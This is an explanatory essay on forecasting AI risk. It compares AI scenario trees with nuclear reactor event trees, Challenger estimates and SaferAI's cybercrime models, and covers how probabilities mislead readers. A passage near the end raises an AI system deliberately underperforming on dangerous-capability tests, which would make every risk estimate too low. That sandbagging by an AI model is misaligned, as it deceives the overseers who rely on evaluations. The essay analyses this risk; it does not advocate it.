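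The project preferred a second model, which began with the date when AI would match the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up included a curve fitted to past scores on those tasks, but titotal found that the code didn't use the curve and that the forecasters had entered the dates themselves. Lifland said the fit had informed their choice. Readers could easily have thought the dates were calculated from the data, when they were closer to the unsupported probabilities on a scenario tree.

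Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the errors found and promised corrections. They agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought titotal's alternative was less plausible. They replied that nobody can yet test every important part of such a model, that forecasters should use judgement where data runs out, and that publishing the least bad model lets other people improve on it. They also said that someone who rejected the accelerating curve but accepted the rest of the model would still get a more than 10% chance of superhuman programmers by the end of 2027. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but it doesn't add support for the exact dates. By August 2026 the project had written that disagreement over the shape of the trend could produce "vastly different predictions".

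### Three revisions in a year

The story's predictions have done better than titotal's criticism might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd considers the story one of the most accurate forecasts he scored. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A model with an arbitrary curve can still be roughly right for a year or two, particularly if its authors already had good judgement about AI.

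The AI Futures Project's own dates have moved a lot. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that better methods had made them somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

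Less than three months later they changed their minds again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

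People should change a forecast when something they thought very unlikely happens. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the August model, and thought there was a 40% chance of such a speed-up if the model was wrong. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only about 47% sure of the model. But METR's figure is an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7, and much of the reason for the revision would disappear. The authors say they reached no strong conclusion about why their model had failed.

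Some of the forecast changes that newspapers reported were not real. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, which the project published in January 2026, several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median. The two can differ by years within a single forecast. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still see an even chance that the event will come after 2030.

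### Answers that change with the question

Forecasts can also change with the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. As with Linda the bank teller, naming a specific route seems to have made the outcome more believable.

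The effect on dates was larger. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and her colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the jobs. A similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. A newspaper could have accurately reported either of two dates from the 2023 survey, 69 years apart. It could also have reported the extinction risk as 5% or 16%, because the median answer to the first question was 5%, but a minority with very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

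The public's answers depend even more on the format. In a companion survey to the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, asking for extinction risks as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, produced estimates a million times lower than asking for percentages. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a tenfold effect on the superforecasters' answers would exceed the gap between their 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

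New arguments can change people's estimates too. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, answered questions and objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event. The survey used the first extinction question from Grace's survey, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven probability ranges.

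| Familiarity with the topic | People | Gave a higher range afterwards | Gave a lower range afterwards | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose by one answer range, from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is also an author of the study. The fall among experts is based on the answers of two people.

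Newcomers can reasonably change their minds when they first hear the arguments, but their new numbers depend heavily on which speaker they happened to hear. A talk by a good sceptic might have moved them the other way. After about an hour, their confidence had also risen by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The tournament forecasters' numbers were more stable, barely changing in four months, but Karger and colleagues attribute this to stubbornness, so a stable number may not mean that a forecaster has considered all the arguments.

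### Does faster progress mean more danger?

All the results so far concern the early branches of a scenario tree. In Carlsmith's chain, benchmark scores bear on Possibility, and revenue and workplace use bear on Incentives. None of these results tests whether systems that don't seek power are much harder to build, or whether people could regain control after a serious failure. Both probabilities are conditional on a capability that nobody has yet observed, and a forecaster could be right about every benchmark until 2030 and still be badly wrong about both.

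People who expected slow progress should now expect capable AI sooner. This should raise their estimate of the danger only to the extent that their optimism came from doubting that such AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. By these answers, a typical superforecaster who became certain that the technology would exist by 2070 should roughly quadruple her estimate. Her estimate would still be about a sixth of the experts' under the same assumption, because most of the disagreement was about what happens after the technology arrives.

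General AI might be more dangerous if it arrives early, since that leaves less time for safety research. Suppose a superforecaster sees a 10% chance that it arrives before 2030, with a 2.8% risk of extinction, and a 90% chance that it arrives later, with a 0.8% risk. Her overall estimate of extinction risk is then 1%. If she becomes sure that general AI will arrive before 2030, her estimate rises to 2.8%. The increase depends on her belief that an early arrival is more dangerous. That belief seems sensible, but no benchmark has tested it.

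The institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy on the questions that had come due with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. More accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest. There were too few AI questions to rule out a connection, but the result doesn't support the argument that superforecasters are probably wrong about the danger because they were wrong about AI progress. Nor does it support using the record to show that either the pessimists or the optimists are right.

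The record of underestimated progress does give forecasters a reason to be less sure of their estimates for the later branches, and this changes extreme estimates the most. If the superforecaster at 1% decides there is a 20% chance that the experts understand the danger better than she does and that their 6% is right, her estimate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. If Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, gave the same weight to the experts' 6%, his estimate would fall to about 81%. Greater uncertainty therefore raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, but it doesn't show which are closer to the truth.

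Forecasters could learn more by testing themselves on conditional questions that will soon have answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been more accurate on a question about capability.

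## What happened when engineers put expert guesses on event trees?

In the early 1970s, American nuclear engineers wanted to know the probability of a core meltdown in a commercial reactor of the usual American design. None had ever happened, so they had nothing to count, and a reactor has too many parts for anyone to work out the probability from physics alone. They built trees instead, using data where they had it and judgement where they didn't. Regulators and critics have since had fifty years to assess how useful the results were, which makes this the longest trial of the method.

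### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the commission, liked the idea but wondered whether they dared to try it. The project took sixty people three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its report number.

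Rasmussen's team used two kinds of tree. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the failure of one of those systems and traces back to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it.

Suppose a cooling system has two pumps but needs only one, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if both draw water through the same valve, and the valve sticks shut one time in 1,000, the system fails about one time in 900. An engineer who overlooks the valve will think the system is eleven times safer than it is.

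The team had records of how often pumps, pipes and valves fail, although some came from other industries. Where records were missing, engineers supplied subjective probabilities. The trees gave a probability of core melt of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way. The team then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data. They concluded that, with 100 reactors operating, a reactor accident was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

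### What the reviewers criticised

After two years of controversy, the regulator asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted the trees themselves as simple logic but objected to much of what the team had put into them. They could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the real uncertainty was larger than a factor of five.

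The reviewers' most striking example was the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in 100 has a cause that affects every rod, all three fail once in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher.

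They preferred an estimate that the regulator's staff had since made from a real event. In 659 reactor-years, tests had found a reactor's shutdown system out of order once. If such a fault lasts two weeks before a monthly test finds it, the system is unavailable for 1/659 × 2/52 of the time, or about 1 in 17,000. This was four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400, a much smaller error than the team's method could have produced.

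Understating the uncertainty matters even when the central estimate is right. The figures in WASH-1400 were medians of skewed distributions, whose averages are higher. If the factor of five covers 90% of the possibilities, a median of 1 in 20,000 implies an average of about 1 in 12,000. If the real uncertainty was a factor of 20, the average was about 1 in 3,800. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average, so the narrow range made reactors look safer.

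The reviewers defended the use of guesswork. They pointed out that racetrack odds are only opinions, yet match the results remarkably well over time. Rasmussen's engineers had guessed the probabilities of individual steps, never of a whole core melt, and most knew the kind of event they were judging. The reviewers made an exception for events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting, and wanted extra caution with any result that depended on one. By this standard, Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment also calls for extra caution, because nobody has experienced such an event.

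Some errors in WASH-1400 made reactors look too dangerous. For instance, the team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry reply, argued that the study's estimate of average risk was probably twelve times too high. It also argued that the error range was thirteen times too narrow, so the two sides at least agreed that the study had claimed too much precision.

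### What changed after Three Mile Island

In January 1979, the regulator accepted the criticisms in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents if they had enough data.

Ten weeks later, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and stuck, cooling water escaped, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, although little radioactivity got out. The accident combined an interruption to normal operation, a small leak and human error, all of which WASH-1400 had identified as important sources of risk. The regulator had concentrated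 on the sudden rupture of the largest pipes, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that its priorities did not reflect WASH-1400's findings.

The accident restored the trees' credibility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioned a new study of five plants, NUREG-1150, and completed it in 1990. It had outside experts review the draft because it planned to use the findings in its policy on severe accidents. The biggest change was in how the team handled judgement. Panels of specialists received training in probability, heard the evidence, gave distributions instead of single numbers and wrote down their reasons. Analysts then carried the specialists' disagreements through to the final results.

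The new study also showed how much reactors differ. For accidents that began with a plant's own equipment, the highest of the five average estimates was more than 80 times the lowest. Rasmussen's team had analysed two reactors in detail and applied the results to 100.

### Did the trees rank dangers better than they measured them?

Many engineers concluded from this history that event trees are good at finding weak points but poor at estimating total risk. Three Mile Island supports the conclusion about weak points, and so does an earlier case. Rasmussen's team had found that a fault involving check valves contributed the most risk in one type of reactor, and operators of the affected plants dealt with it.

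The evidence against the total is weaker than people often suppose. American commercial plants of this type have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years and have had one core melt. If the chance of a melt were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years would be 18%, so the accident was a mild surprise. Exactly one melt would be only about twice as likely if the true rate were 1 in 4,000. Operators also made their plants safer after 1979, so the later years don't test the original estimate. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right, but nobody could measure whether they were.

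Rankings can be wrong too. If every estimate in a tree is ten times too low, the order stays the same, but errors that differ between estimates can change it. Suppose one accident's estimated probability is four times another's, and each estimate has an independent uncertainty of a factor of five. The order then has a 16% chance of being wrong. With a factor of 20, the chance is 30%.

The trees ranked mechanical failures fairly well, but engineers could not rely on them to rank every danger, because analysts omitted some and dismissed others too early. WASH-1400 treated fires and earthquakes as negligible, which the reviewers doubted. One of the two reactors it studied was at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). NUREG-1150 later found that fires there contributed more to the risk of core damage than all the accidents that began with equipment failures.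 In 2011, a single tsunami led to the melting of three reactor cores at Fukushima in Japan.

Human error also remains hard to rank. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objects that plant risk assessments use rates of worker error far below those seen in operating experience. If that is right, the assessments make human error look less important than mechanical failure, and a plant could spend its money on the wrong repairs.

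### The Space Shuttle

NASA had developed some of the methods that Rasmussen's team used, but made little use of numerical risk assessment for the Space Shuttle. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones.

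Feynman pointed out that if the risk per flight were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of earlier rockets should have ruled that figure out. About 1 in 25 unmanned rockets had failed, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The probability of losing at least two is 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000.

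The managers' number was badly misleading, and it did not come from a carefully built tree. But asking for numbers exposed a disagreement that the word "safe" could have hidden. Feynman could then ask each group for its reasons, and the engineers had better ones. People who estimate AI risk can also compare their reasons, but they have nothing like the record of earlier rockets to settle the argument.

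### Trees for AI-assisted cybercrime

In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, adapted the engineers' approach to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. The researchers estimate the yearly damage from each kind by multiplying four factors. In this invented example, AI raises every factor by half.

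| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal gangs | 100 | 150 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 7.5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $101 million |

The chance of success depends on completing every step in a chain of up to 14, such as breaking in, moving through the network and copying files. Experts judge the chance of each step assuming the one before it succeeded. The researchers based the figures without AI mainly on past incidents, published statistics and experts' corrections.

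To estimate AI's effect, the researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest an AI could reliably do, and then to estimate each factor for criminals using that AI. The answers link test scores to damage, so the researchers can estimate the risk from a new AI system by looking up its score, without questioning the experts again. However, the experts have to imagine what an AI's ability to solve a puzzle implies about its usefulness for robbing a company.

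The researchers collected the answers with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and revise their estimates privately. To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Using one expert at a time preserves some of the connections between answers, since someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others.

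Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and had one human expert check the answers for implausible values.

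### How the experts and the language model went wrong

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's has reason to give wider ranges. Some did, but others hardly adjusted theirs. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the expert's distance from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

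Murray and colleagues also report some plain mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the estimate without it, and the expert seems to have overlooked the estimate without AI. Another gave the same estimate for every task, however difficult. To check one of the human reviewers, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

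Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The computer multiplies the factors, so such differences compound. If Claude's figures for attackers, attacks and damage were all 70% lower, the experts' total would be 37 times Claude's. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

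For two scenarios, the results implied that the AI systems of October 2025 made attackers less dangerous. Claude had reasoned that unreliable tools might hinder skilled hackers, which is possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI, and removing the high end of a range lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help defenders set priorities. The nuclear regulator took much the same position in 1979, with better evidence. Eight of the nine AI scenarios depend on simulated experts whose errors vary from one factor to another, which can change a ranking. At least one prediction is testable. In one model, each ransomware gang carries out many more attacks once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks, and security companies should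 be able to see whether this happens.

### Open problems and the EU's code

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a workshop with 22 experts to list what AI risk models still lack. One problem is that most models treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten factors has 45.

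Modellers can analyse only a few of the ways in which AI could cause harm, so their totals tend to be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but a regulator needs an upper bound to establish that a system is safe. As more criminals adopt AI, modellers will also find it harder to estimate how much damage would occur without it, because incident databases seldom record what part AI played.

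Workshop participants suggested building several models and comparing them. Two models' damage estimates might differ by a factor of ten, yet the same defence might prevent the most harm in both. That agreement would be useful, but it is weak evidence if both models' numbers come from the same few experts or the same language model. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is partly circular.

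Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to model the most serious risks from their most advanced systems and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They also agree to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define them. A company may express its estimate as a probability distribution or as ranges of probability and damage, but it can also comply without giving any numbers, by using a rating such as "moderate".

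### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

AI trees and reactor trees use the same logic, and both can give wrong estimates if the people building them overlook shared causes or miss routes to disaster. The nuclear engineers' remedies, such as outside review and written reasons for each guess, should work for AI too.

Probabilities are much harder to estimate for AI scenarios than for reactors. Engineers can test a pump every month and count its failures, and they can use data from thousands of similar pumps to make estimates for a new reactor. Some steps in a cyberattack have comparable records, but these are incomplete because victims often conceal attacks and seldom notice the ones that fail. A step such as humanity regaining control from a hostile AI has no components that engineers could test in this way.

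A reactor also stays much the same for decades, and engineers know what each component is for. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they have no complete blueprint to draw a fault tree from. WASH-1400 took three years, but AI companies release stronger systems every few months. Touzet and colleagues also found that nuclear power, aviation and three other industries never rely on probabilities alone. For example, a reactor needs a containment building however unlikely a meltdown appears to be. AI developers can rarely offer such firm guarantees, so their safety arguments depend more on the estimates.

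Adversaries cause a further problem because they respond to defences. Suppose half of all attackers use a method that succeeds 30% of the time and the other half use one that succeeds 25% of the time, so 27.5% of attacks succeed overall. On a tree, blocking the first method would reduce this to 12.5%. But if the attackers who used it switch to the second, the rate falls only to 25%. So even a tree that ranks weak points correctly can greatly exaggerate the benefit of fixing the worst one.

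The AI system itself might be an adversary. If it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, every estimate based on its scores would be too low at once. Murray and colleagues currently treat the test results as accurate in their models, but they acknowledge that the possibility of deliberate underperformance could outweigh every other source of uncertainty in them.

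## Do numbers mislead the people who read them?

The researchers who modelled AI-assisted cybercrime advised against using their exact numbers for decisions, but readers may do so anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people have "a strong cognitive bias" to take a risk more seriously when it has a number on it. American intelligence agencies have had the same worry. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council said it avoided numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. Experiments can test these claims about how readers behave.

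### Numbers and risky decisions

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports two experiments with 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers, and about 3,000 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants read fictional proposals, such as a raid to free three hostages in Syria. Some got the chances in words and others in numbers. In one version of the raid, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be at a certain compound, and if they were there, soldiers were "very likely" (80%) to be able to bring them out alive. Participants then rated their support for the raid and for waiting to gather more information on seven-point scales.

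Numbers made a group of 199 officials less willing to act and more willing to wait, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. The online readers were also more cautious when they saw numbers. In a separate group of 208 officials who read three scenarios, support was lower overall with numbers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

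Friedman and colleagues leave open why this happened. One possibility is that numbers let readers combine the steps. The chance that the hostages are there and get out alive is 65% × 80%, or 52%, but readers can't multiply "likely" by "very likely". That would be a reason to put numbers on scenario trees. Or the numbers may have made the raid look riskier. The worded version described civilian casualties as "unlikely", while the numerical version gave them a 35% chance. People typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, according to an older review that the paper uses elsewhere, so those who read the words may have pictured a safer raid.

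The results apply only loosely to P(doom). Both descriptions of the raid included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, which headlines about P(doom) often omit. The meaning of caution is also less obvious for AI, because a cautious minister might delay either a new AI system or the law that would restrict it.

In the other experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves, for questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had error scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases. They also gave more extreme answers, on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used phrases. Scoring a phrase requires converting it into a number, and other conversions reduced the gap in error scores to as little as 6%. Among participants with better-than-average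 accuracy, there was no significant difference between percentages and phrases.

Asking for a number may push a weak forecaster towards a more extreme opinion than she would have expressed in words. Training seems to help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved probability judgements in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

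### Why extra digits are persuasive

Precise numbers seem to attract more trust than round ones. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a study in which people thought someone who answered "2,611 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles". In a second part, 163 paid participants guessed the prices of various items and preferred advisers who suggested figures like $63 over those who suggested $60. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could exploit this.

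Readers have some reason to trust precise numbers. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tend to be more accurate, and that precision provides information beyond their stated confidence. Someone who gives a distance as 2,611 miles has probably looked it up. Scenario trees weaken this connection, because multiplying probabilities adds digits even when the probabilities are guesses. The digits after the 5 in Carlsmith's 5.1376%, for example, reflect no knowledge about AI.

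*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may take precision as a sign of expertise unless it seems unwarranted. A forecaster would probably find 5.1376% absurdly precise, but a newcomer might assume that a model produced it. The experiments used distances and prices, so we can't tell from them how large the effect would be for a probability of catastrophe.

### Do readers notice a range?

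An author could try to avoid false precision by giving a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this makes readers trust the author less. The study gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. In the unemployment text, everyone read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were out of work. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others also read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average ratings across the three topics.

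| What readers saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| The estimate and a sentence admitting uncertainty | 5.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The range made the number seem less certain but reduced trust only a little, if at all. The same team then ran a test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, where adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% didn't measurably reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found similar results for Covid statistics in 12 countries. But *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in some earlier studies, ranges made 25% to 49% of people think the source honest and competent, and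 gave 8% to 20% the opposite impression.

This is good news for a statistics office that deserves trust, but readers should trust an unsupported probability less once they learn how little there is behind it, and a range may not have that effect. In a British follow-up, Kerr and colleagues showed some readers a forecast of 591 Covid deaths a day and others the same forecast with a range of 371 to 1,081. Both groups thought the forecast about equally uncertain, although the top of the range was nearly three times the bottom. Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range around the unemployment figure, with no clear effect on how uncertain readers thought the figure was. Someone who reads "5%, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%" may therefore remember only the 5%.

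Adding the word "estimated" didn't make numbers seem uncertain either. The plain sentence admitting uncertainty had the largest effect. Kerr and colleagues advise communicators to avoid such sentences because they reduce trust, but for P(doom) that is a reason to include one. Writing "this is a guess, and I could easily be wrong by a factor of ten" is more likely to give readers the right impression than writing "an estimated 5%".

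### What readers make of words

Words can mislead badly too. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes an example from the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success, but their written report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and he approved the invasion.

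Some organisations try to solve this problem by defining their phrases, but people who talk about AI risk have no agreed definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues surveyed members of the public in 24 countries and found that they took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than its scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, drew up new definitions based on how people use the phrases, and readers understood these better than the ones the IPCC and the American and British intelligence services were using.

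Vague words also suit people who want to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* presents evidence that experts are more likely to use numbers when they want to communicate the truth and words when they want to steer their audience. A false number may feel like a lie, but "a serious risk" is hard to prove false. Replacing P(doom) with adjectives could therefore remove false precision but leave readers worse informed.

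### How precise can a forecaster usefully be?

If rounding a forecast doesn't make it less accurate, its extra digits were useless. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bands, moved each forecast to the middle of its band, and measured how much its squared penalty rose. With three bands, for example, a forecast of 90% becomes 83%. The table shows the increase on the median question.

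| Number of bands | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (roughly "likely" and "unlikely") | 22% | 142% |
| 3 (low, medium and high) | 7% | 55% |
| 7 | 1.2% | 10% |

Information is therefore lost when forecasters use vague words instead of numbers, and the best forecasters lose the most. Six probability bands were enough to preserve accuracy on the average question, but the average superforecaster could use about eleven. Forecasters who had an hour of training or worked in teams could make finer distinctions, while education and skill with numbers made no significant difference.

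Eleven equal bands would each be about 9 percentage points wide, so the lowest would contain the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, the AI experts' 3%, and Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe. Such bands slightly understate how finely superforecasters can distinguish probabilities near 0% and 100%, where rounding reduced their accuracy most. But for forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved accuracy on the typical question.

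The study supports fine distinctions on some AI branches, such as whether a system will reach a certain benchmark score by the spring, but not on a branch about 2070. Its forecasters answered, on average, 76 days before a question closed, and every question had a clear answer that they eventually learned. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", and she limited her defence of numbers to geopolitical forecasting.

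Moving each of Carlsmith's six probabilities to the middle of one of three bands changes his total only slightly, from 5.1% to 4.3%. That is partly luck, since some figures go up and others go down. If he had given 67% for Possibility instead of 65%, it would have landed in the top band, and the rounded total would have been 7.2%. It is therefore best to round only at the end of the calculation.

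### Adjectives and percentages in the AI debate

When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she gave her P(doom) as 15% and called that optimistic. A listener might have guessed 1% from the word "optimistic" alone, or taken her for a pessimist from the number alone. The word and the number together show how much risk someone could accept and still feel hopeful.

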